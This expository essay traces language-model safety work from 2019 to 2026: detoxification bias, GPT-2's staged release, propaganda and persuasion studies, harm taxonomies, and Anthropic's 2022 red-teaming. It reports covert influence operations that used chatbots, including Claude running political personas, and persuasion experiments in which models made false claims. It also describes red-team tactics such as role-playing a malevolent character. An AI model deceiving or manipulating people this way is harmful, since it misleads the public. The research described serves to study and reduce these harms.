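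That ratio comes from an extreme setting, but people also noticed a difference at more ordinary settings. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with plain GPT-2's. Detoxification lowered quality for both varieties of English, but more for African American English. The models were especially likely to change the subject. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African American English might have to write in another variety to get a useful answer. They also mention Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

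Both teams trace the damage to the labels in the toxicity data. Jigsaw's early classifier had learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and other words for minorities carry the same risk because so much online abuse targets these groups. Classifiers can also learn a bias against African American English because raters who don't know the dialect sometimes mistake it for rudeness. Each detoxification method passes these errors on. Data filters remove harmless pages by and about minorities. PPLM and rejecting samples push the model's output away from the language used in such pages. Further training on supposedly clean text does the same if the text contains little of that language.

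Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to reject samples, because grading a model with the same classifier that filtered its output would hide these errors. But the separate classifier was trained on the public comments that Jigsaw released, so it may have shared some of Perspective's mistakes. Human ratings showed that the automatic score could be misleading. When the researchers prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, its automatically scored toxicity probability was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English, but raters found little toxicity in either case and no clear difference between them.

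The explanation is plausible and fits the finding that stronger detoxification widened the gap, but Xu and colleagues did not test it more directly by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. They acknowledge that some of the general loss in quality probably came from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets. African American English may differ more from those comments than white-aligned English does, and that mismatch would then explain part of the gap.

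Measurements of loss can also miss this kind of bias altogether. Welbl and colleagues argue this mathematically for systems that reject samples. Suppose a filter rejects nearly every text that mentions a female actor, letting each through with probability ε. For a text of n tokens, this raises the loss per token by at most −(ln ε)/n. Even if ε is one in a hundred million, the increase for a 1,000-token text is no more than about 0.018, less than one per cent of the model's normal loss.

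### Dangerous help in polite language

Welbl and colleagues listed harmful text that would not usually count as toxic, including incorrect medical information and disinformation that misleads voters. Polite instructions for making a weapon would not usually count as toxic either, so these methods for reducing toxicity would have done little to stop a model from giving them.

RealToxicityPrompts was also unsuited to testing whether a model would give such help. Its prompts are sentence fragments from the web, and few people would request instructions that way. The continuations are 20 tokens long, which is enough for an insult but too short for most usable instructions.

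Some of the methods could have served other purposes. Liu and colleagues also used DExperts to make text more positive or negative, training it on film reviews instead of toxic comments, and they warned that someone could use the technique to generate hateful text. A team could have tried training an anti-expert on dangerous instructions to steer a model away from them, but it would have needed examples and a way to score the results, and RealToxicityPrompts provided neither.

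## Why was disinformation the main misuse fear from 2019 to 2021?

OpenAI had a different worry about GPT-2, the model on which researchers tested most of these detoxification methods. It feared misuse, and when it announced the model in February 2019, it declined to publish the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists as possible misuses misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing.

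All of these are ways of deceiving or harassing people with text. The list does not include help with weapons, which is reasonable given what GPT-2 could do. By OpenAI's account, the model wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do poorly on highly technical ones. Instructions for a weapon have to be correct, but a fake news story can contain errors and still sound right to someone skimming it.

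Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election had also made online propaganda an urgent political subject. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran much of that campaign, needed hundreds of people to operate its fake accounts and write their posts. A program that could write fluent text for almost nothing seemed likely to remove one of the main costs of influence operations, which are organised, covert attempts to shape public opinion.

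### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about 8 per cent of the full model's 1.5 billion. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it switched from withholding the full model to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions over time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, selected partners studied the larger versions in private.

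In a report on the process, OpenAI sorted possible malicious users into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, and the middle tier was people who could program well enough to build a malicious product. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. OpenAI watched online forums for signs that anyone was using GPT-2 to do harm. When it published the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases.

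This is decent evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public. It is much weaker evidence about state-backed groups, which don't, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also can't show whether the caution worked. For most of those nine months the public had only the weaker versions, so a lack of misuse would be expected whether withholding the full model had prevented it or the model had never been very dangerous.

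### "Too dangerous to release"

According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was the first time a major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract publicity. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before other researchers could examine it, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse had followed.

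In *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient addressed to the organisation, Hugh Zhang agreed that OpenAI was right to worry about misuse, but thought GPT-2's samples were too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. In one showcased sample, a news story about unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He also distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing that a virus exists doesn't protect anyone from it. Deception is much less effective once people know it is possible, so Zhang argued that the best protection against fake text was to make the technology widely known. Secrecy would also stop other researchers from checking and building on the work.

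One weakness of the comparison with Photoshop is that although scepticism protects people from believing fakes, a public that distrusts everything may also dismiss true reports. Another, raised in The Gradient's reply *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, is that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI made only modest claims for its decision. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, two of its researchers, said in a discussion reported by VentureBeat that they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment in its announcement and conceded that others could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

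Others reproduced GPT-2 before the nine months were up. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released a copy of the full-size model in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. Jack Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's announcement, came to believe that the policy had backfired. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is speculation, but his argument about cost is firmer. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 in 2019 and, by his rough estimate, $250 five years later, so withholding it could only have delayed copies.

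### Would anyone believe it?

Clark also regrets that OpenAI did too few experiments to support its list of misuses. The main exception was synthetic news. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. In a later Cornell survey, the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

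The full model's text scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version's, and OpenAI took this as a reason to publish the full model. The reasoning was sound in that anyone who wanted to write fake news could already download the smaller version, so the decision depended on how much the full model would add. But the survey measured only whether text seems credible, and readers can find an article credible without changing their minds.

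Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied a narrower danger, extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models generated propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but the researchers did not test whether the text would recruit anyone.

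Software for detecting machine-written text offered limited protection. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and one post in a hundred were synthetic, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flag 495 written by people. Only about 16 per cent of its flags would be correct.

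### Six jobs for a propagandist

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, wrote much better than GPT-2. OpenAI gave access to Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who tested it for *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021). They divided the work of a disinformation campaign into six tasks and tried GPT-3 on each, usually with a person writing the prompts and choosing among the outputs.

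| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story that fits a given worldview, from a headline | Did well, and consistently so after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new point of view | Did reasonably well in a small test |
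| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Messages that divide people by race, religion or other traits | With a human, credible messages in minutes, some using racist stereotypes |
| Persuasion | Messages that change people's views on foreign policy | With a human, changed the answers of survey respondents |

In the persuasion task, people read five short messages about sanctions on China, and the share who opposed sanctions doubled. Humans had selected the messages, so the result reflects a person working with GPT-3, not the model alone. Buchanan and colleagues consider their findings a low estimate because a government would have more resources and fewer scruples. But the survey may overstate the effect in another respect, because it put the messages in front of respondents, whereas social network users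 can scroll past them.

GPT-3 tended to lose focus and take extreme positions, but these faults mattered less for propaganda than for most other work, because neither stops a conspiracy theory from spreading. Even so, the study concluded that no existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, Buchanan said the main gain was scale, because operators could try many versions of a message and keep what worked. The study advised platforms to target the fake accounts that spread propaganda, since identifying the author of a text is hard.

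Goldstein, Chao and colleagues later ran a larger test of persuasion, published in 2024 as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write its own versions. For each topic, they gave it a sentence or two stating the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. More than 8,000 Americans took part. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompts or discarded weak articles, GPT-3's text was about as persuasive as the original.

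By the time GPT-3 was in use, a language model could do much of a propagandist's writing. Both studies leave out distribution, which may well be the harder part. A campaign still needs accounts that look real and an audience that pays attention to them.

### What customers actually did with GPT-3

OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 through an API since 2020, so it could watch for misuse directly. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some promoted dubious medical products with spam, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had not expected some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected.

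OpenAI initially capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A trial with longer answers then showed that the cap had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk, which agrees with Buchanan and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-3 was best at writing short, repetitive messages.

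The record is biased because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent state operation would try harder to hide than a seller of fake cures. Its customers had also applied for access and knew that the company might be watching. The figures therefore can't show that influence operations were rare, but they do show that a policy built around one imagined attacker had missed a great deal of ordinary abuse. In response, OpenAI built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and complained that existing tests were either too narrow or treated everything as toxicity.

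Clark explains that in 2019 he and his colleagues had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with GPT-2. Few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and most misuse began only once there were tools that anyone could operate, such as ChatGPT. Everything on the 2019 list of misuses did eventually happen, he writes, but mostly with much better systems and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks the most disruptive use by 2024 was filling the web with low-grade text to make money, which the list had left out.

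### Influence operations with a chatbot

State-linked operators did use language models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix computer code. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Between early 2024 and October 2025 the company reported more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams and hacking, and found that in general they used AI to speed up familiar methods.

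In 2025, Anthropic reported a case close to what Buchanan and colleagues had imagined, a campaign in which managers give instructions to a machine instead of a team of writers. A commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media. Claude wrote for them and decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts reached many real users, but none of their content went viral.

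These reports come from the companies whose products the operators used, and cover only what those companies caught. Click counts are also a poor measure of slow changes in opinion. Still, the pattern has lasted through several generations of models, which suggests that making text easier to produce did not remove the main obstacle.

### Persuasion leaves the list of catastrophic risks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, originally tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The highest level of concern was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025) dropped the category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline stating that the company no longer saw mass manipulation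 and disinformation as a critical risk.

OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under that definition, a manipulated election counts only if it leads to deaths or losses on that scale. The company kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. It argued that many of the remaining problems needed solutions from society at large. Zhang had similarly argued in 2019 for access controls on destructive technologies and public awareness of deceptive ones.

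Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but says OpenAI still has its own responsibility. He also argues that a model meeting the old threshold, able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, would surely be capable of severe harm. This is a strong objection to removing the category altogether, but it concerns an ability far beyond anything in the influence operations that companies had caught.

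Experiments published after the change made the subject harder to ignore. Clark described one in which 1,242 Americans answered quiz questions while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both directions. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training in persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective methods led models to make more factual claims, and more of those claims were false than with other methods.

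Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the estimated effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to do that.

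In 2019 OpenAI worried about large numbers of fake articles and posts. The newer results concern conversations in which a model answers one person's objections, and people now have such conversations with chatbots every day. The operator of a popular assistant already has the audience that covert campaigns have struggled to find. If the operator changed how the assistant discussed politics, deliberately or by accident, it could influence many people without using fake accounts.

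Manipulation has since returned to company policies. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the abilities its safety framework tracks, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. OpenAI returned to the topic in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company sets risk levels for the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release rather than test for it beforehand.

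Monitoring suits influence operations that use OpenAI's own service, because the harm depends on what an operator does with the text, which a test before release can't show. It doesn't work for models that anyone can download and run in private. Buchanan predicted in 2021 that such models would make the technology very hard to lock down. The fear in 2019 was premature given the state of the technology, and it was wrong to treat writing as the main obstacle to propaganda. The persuasion experiments give companies a better reason to test for manipulation than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2.

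## What did the harm taxonomies of 2021 and 2022 include and omit?

GPT-3's customers used it for so many purposes that neither toxicity scores nor monitoring for propaganda could cover everything that might go wrong. In 2021 and 2022, researchers tried to get an overview by writing harm taxonomies, which are grouped lists of the ways a technology may cause harm.

Lowering a single score could also make something else worse. When Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind detoxified a model, they made it worse at African American English. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), also at DeepMind, cite this result in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* as a reason to consider the whole range of risks when reducing any one of them. Tests existed for only some of the risks they listed, so a developer that relied on the available tests could easily miss the rest.

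### The case against ever larger models

Earlier in 2021, in the influential critique *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and by early 2021 another Google model, Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first objects to the environmental harm of large language models. It cites an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The 284 tonnes include an automated search for the best network design, so the estimate is a poor guide to ordinary training. A single training run of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper's argument about who bears the harm is stronger. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, but nobody was building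 comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

Bender and colleagues also objected to the training data. A huge collection of web pages can still represent a narrow group of people. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. Word lists can narrow the data further, much as toxicity filters do. One large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This probably also removed many pages by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much data as a team can document.

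The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. People tend to read fluent text as if someone meant it and could answer for it. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Researchers still argue over whether models understand language, but a fluent mistake can mislead readers either way.

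The paper led to a dispute at Google, where Timnit Gebru helped lead the ethics team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her nine days before a conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google described her departure as a resignation. The published version lists four authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender credits seven people, including Margaret Mitchell, in the slides for a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021). The paper's criticisms still reached DeepMind, which was part of the same corporate group. DeepMind was working on its taxonomy during those months, and Weidinger and colleagues cite the paper repeatedly.

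The University of Washington's news service reported that Bender called the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. But the paper is an argument about the direction of research, and a developer could not easily use it as a checklist. The DeepMind taxonomy was closer to a checklist.

### Twenty-one risks in six areas

Weidinger and 22 colleagues worked on their list of risks from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They drew on research in fields such as AI safety, linguistics and gender studies, and on news and civil society reports, then added risks from their own experience. Most entries begin with an invented exchange between a user and a model. They labelled a risk "observed" if it was already well documented and needed a remedy, and "anticipated" if its likelihood needed further study.

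| Area | Examples of risks | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, toxic language, poor performance in some languages | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | Leaked private data, revealed secrets | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | False information, bad medical or legal advice | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | Disinformation, fraud, malicious code, surveillance | 0 | 4 |
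| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on human-like systems, exploited trust | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Energy use, worse jobs, unequal access | 2 | 2 |

Toxic language, the main subject of earlier safety work, is one entry out of 21.

The labels "observed" and "anticipated" are applied inconsistently. Bad medical advice counts as observed on the basis of a test in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 agreed that a fictitious patient should kill themselves. Leading users into unethical acts also counts as observed, because GPT-3 did badly in tests of ethical judgement. No user came to harm in either example. Disinformation counts only as anticipated, although a blog post that a student had produced with GPT-3 had reached the top of the website Hacker News, and few readers had noticed that a machine wrote it.

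In practice, "observed" often meant that someone had seen a model produce bad text. Researchers can check for that by running the model alone, but evidence of misuse or unhealthy reliance requires attackers or users. This made offensive and false text look like established problems and malicious use look more speculative.

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a later, shorter version that keeps the six areas and 21 risks but describes a more systematic method. DeepMind researchers held workshops to identify risks, including some that had not yet appeared, and then searched the literature for gaps. The paper covers anticipated risks in separate subsections and in less detail. It also drops the word "toxicity" from the name of the first area, which became "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion".

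### Harms from 172 publications

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, covered a much wider range of technology, including search engines, face recognition and voice assistants. Most of them worked at Google. They searched a database of computing research for terms such as "algorithmic harm", followed citations and asked their contacts for more. They ended up with 172 articles and frameworks, and grouped the harms described in them into five types:

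- Representational harms demean, stereotype or erase social groups.
- Allocative harms deny people opportunities or money, such as jobs and loans.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups.
- Interpersonal harms include harassment, loss of privacy and damage to wellbeing.
- Societal harms affect politics, culture, the economy or the environment.

This list describes in more detail who suffers. Weidinger and colleagues have one entry for models that perform worse for some groups, while Shelby and colleagues separate the consequences into feeling excluded, spending extra effort to make the product work, and losing its benefits. In one study they cite, speech recognition had an error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. In another study, some speakers had changed how they talked so the software would understand them.

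A list compiled from published research can only include harms that researchers have already written about. Shelby and colleagues chose the search terms "allocative harm" and "representational harm" because those ideas dominated the machine learning literature. Papers about weapons were unlikely to use either term, and the finished list mentions weapons of war only in passing, under political harms. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that any taxonomy directs attention to some issues over others, and that theirs could limit its users' imagination.

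### Weapons in an entry about code

The DeepMind list does have an entry for weapons, "Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use". In its invented example, a user asks for a virus to attack the computers of the Panama Canal Authority. Weidinger and colleagues warn that coding tools might help people write malware or software for autonomous weapons. As evidence, they cite the makers of a coding assistant based on GPT-3, who thought such tools might make it cheaper to write malware that changes its features to avoid detection. They also describe an experiment in which GPT-2 wrote false cyber-threat reports that expert analysts believed.

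The entry does not mention biology or chemistry. Instructions for making a pathogen would have fitted better under information hazards, which the authors define as risks from true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Their examples include a NASA security flaw, a method of suicide and a military strategy. Nothing in the list would have led a reader to test for help with biological weapons, even though it had a suitable category.

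Part of the explanation is that the authors deliberately left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk for some of them. Their view of the technology probably mattered too. They argued that larger models alone would not fully solve the problem of false statements, and a model that often gets facts wrong is a poor guide to laboratory work. Bender and colleagues held a similar view. They mentioned users who might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", but their example was advice on avoiding tax, and they assumed the users would know that the answer wasn't credible.

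This was a fair description of GPT-3 but a poor guide to its successors. Companies began writing policies on biological weapons in 2023, about two years after DeepMind finished its list, though how much models help with such weapons remained disputed. The danger of technical help was already conceivable in 2021, since Askell and colleagues mentioned bombs.

### Trust in human-like machines

Weidinger and colleagues covered the risks of conversation better. About a year before ChatGPT's release, they wrote that people might come to treat conversational systems as human-like and expect empathy or sound reasoning from them. They cite research suggesting that people may do so even when they know they are talking to a machine. In one of their invented exchanges, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the model claims to be a qualified therapist.

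They expected trust to grow as models improved. They argued that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it and suffer more from its rare mistakes. This is a useful objection to judging safety by error rates alone. If 100 people each follow the better model's advice, one of them acts on a mistake, while the worse model's 50 mistakes do no harm if it is so obviously unreliable that nobody follows it.

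The section on exploited trust describes users who reveal thoughts and feelings to a chatbot because they don't fear its judgement. A company could use what they disclose to manipulate them or to build an addictive product. Weidinger and colleagues also compared chatbots to online video recommendation systems, some of which encourage excessive use, and thought a chatbot optimised for similar goals might lower its users' wellbeing. Bender and colleagues warned that software designed to imitate people convincingly could do extreme harm.

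These forecasts were right about the mechanism, but the harms they described were milder than those that followed. In their entry on human-like systems, Weidinger and colleagues named disappointment as the psychological harm, for instance when a model proves unsuitable for a task. They did not describe the emotional dependence that later led companies to change their rules. They noted that little research existed on how people interact with powerful chatbots, partly because few outside researchers had access to one.

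### A map without priorities

Weidinger and colleagues called their list a snapshot in time and a starting point that would need updating. This is a good defence against complaints about what they left out, but it doesn't excuse their failure to rank the 21 risks they included. A company with time to study only three would not have learned from the list which three could hurt the most people, or hurt them most severely.

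One reason not to rank the harms in these taxonomies is that a single ranking for all uses of a language model would often be wrong. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), by Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, calls such taxonomies invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for assessing a particular product. False information, for example, may be a high risk when someone asks about politics but a low one when someone is writing a story.

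This reasoning works for false information but less well for dangerous content, because working instructions for a weapon are about as harmful from a homework helper as from a general chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues could have at least roughly estimated the worst plausible outcome of each risk without knowing the product.

Without a ranking of harms, developers had to rely on the "observed" and "anticipated" labels and the existing tests, both of which focused on toxicity and bias. Observed harms needed remedies and benchmarks, while anticipated harms needed more analysis. It is hard to tell how much this influenced companies, but it gave them little reason to address weapons-related harms first.

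Ranking harms by severity can also leave some out. OpenAI later set clear priorities by tracking only risks of severe harm, but it then dropped persuasion because persuasion did not fit the definition. Most of the harms that Shelby and colleagues describe would probably not fit either, because they consist of many small injuries spread over many people.

### From 21 risks to 1,725

The DeepMind taxonomy later shaped a much larger project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. To sort the risks by subject, they started with the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy and changed its categories where the risks didn't fit.

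The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six closely resemble DeepMind's areas. The seventh covers failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue their own goals and systems with dangerous abilities. Weidinger and colleagues had excluded some of these as too distant. By 2026 more than three-quarters of the frameworks included something from this domain.

Other changes fill gaps in the original. The weapons entry now lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it still covers cyberattacks. The overreliance entry includes emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI systems.

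The repository also shows that most lists are partial, with the average framework covering only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest using all 24 as a checklist when reviewing a product, which should help a team notice a risk it had forgotten. But they acknowledge that they did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they call for research to estimate both. The number of frameworks that mention a risk measures how much attention it has received, not its likelihood or severity. Only 7 per cent mention harms from several AI systems interacting, for example, which could mean that the danger is small or that few people have studied it.

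## How did red-teaming in 2022 widen the meaning of harm?

The taxonomies listed many harms but gave developers no method for training a model to avoid them. Researchers at Anthropic began with Askell and colleagues' much shorter 2021 definition of "harmless", which covered both offensive speech and help with dangerous acts.

Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful, honest and harmless" partly because they are easy to remember. They expected the three goals to conflict. For example, an honest answer may hurt the feelings of the person who asked, and an assistant can't serve both someone who wants help building a bomb and the people the bomb might kill. Askell and colleagues did not say how much each kind of harm should count, and the next step was to let other people decide.

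### From a choice to a reward

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues turned the definition into training data by having workers choose between pairs of answers. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to draw out a harmful answer and picked the more harmful of the two, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, they asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful answer. The preference model learned to score the better answer in each pair higher. In the red-teaming data, the better answer was the one the worker had not picked. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to earn high scores.

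Only differences between scores have a meaning. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. During reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score if the assistant drifted far from its original behaviour. The penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected that they didn't need it.

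This method scores every kind of harm on the same scale, so a slur and a plan for a bank robbery both lower the same score. Helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness, since the most helpful answer to a would-be robber is also the most harmful. Preference models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful answer, as did models trained only on harmlessness at identifying the more helpful one. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially for larger models.

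The quality of the choices was harder to fix. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 per cent of a sample of pairs, when chance alone would have given 50 per cent. The company had selected workers for their writing ability rather than their judgement of harm, and hoped that a diverse set of opinions would make up for the noise.

A choice between two answers also shows only which is better, and both may be bad. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the answers that the public version of this dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. They judged only 11.8 per cent acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining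 43.7 per cent were harmful, and had been chosen because the other answer was worse.

These figures show that the preference model had few good answers to learn from. They don't show that the training failed, because a preference model can still learn something from a choice between two bad answers. The workers also had very different ideas of harm. Some asked about violent crime, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The training gave every comparison the same weight.

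### Nearly 39,000 attacks

Later in 2022, Anthropic published a fuller account of its red-teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). For the study, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns. The instructions asked them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and suggested a few topics, but otherwise left them free. Afterwards they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

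The workers did not know which of 12 models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. To compare them, the team had a preference model score every answer and took the worst score in each conversation.

| Model type | How it works | Did larger models resist better? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Sees one example conversation before it answers | No clear change |
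| Prompted | Uses 14 example conversations with a well-behaved assistant | No clear change |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 answers and offers the two that a preference model rates least harmful | No clear change, but hard to attack at every size |
| RLHF | Has been through reinforcement learning to raise the preference model's score | Yes; the largest matched rejection sampling |

The finding that only RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew is encouraging, since developers were planning much larger models. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the trend appears in the preference model's scores and not in the workers' ratings, which showed no clear change with size. RLHF trains a model to raise that score, and Bai and colleagues had found that preference models become less reliable at high scores. The larger models may have been safer, or they may have been better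 at producing text that the preference model scored highly.

The result for prompted models is a good argument for red-teaming. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, including RealToxicityPrompts, giving Anthropic's models example conversations had made them less toxic. But against people who could change tactics, prompted models did no better than plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial.

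### What the workers tried

Reviewers labelled 1,000 of the conversations, choosing up to two topics for each from a list of 20. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech and offensive language, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Three of these are close to the older idea of toxicity. Attempts to get help with unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Self-harm, terrorism, child abuse and animal abuse were less common.

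A map of the whole dataset showed further groups of attacks, including attempts to obtain misinformation and 916 attempts to extract personal details such as home addresses. Reviewers also often used the label "Other", which suggests that no fixed list of harms would have covered everything the workers thought of. One training set now contained insults, advice on crime and invasions of privacy, all covered by a single score.

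The range of harms still depended on who was attacking. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some used a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The published data does not include this kind of attack.

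Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the most prolific or most skilled attackers had distorted the comparison between models, and found that they had not. The check can't show how the models would have responded to attacks nobody tried.

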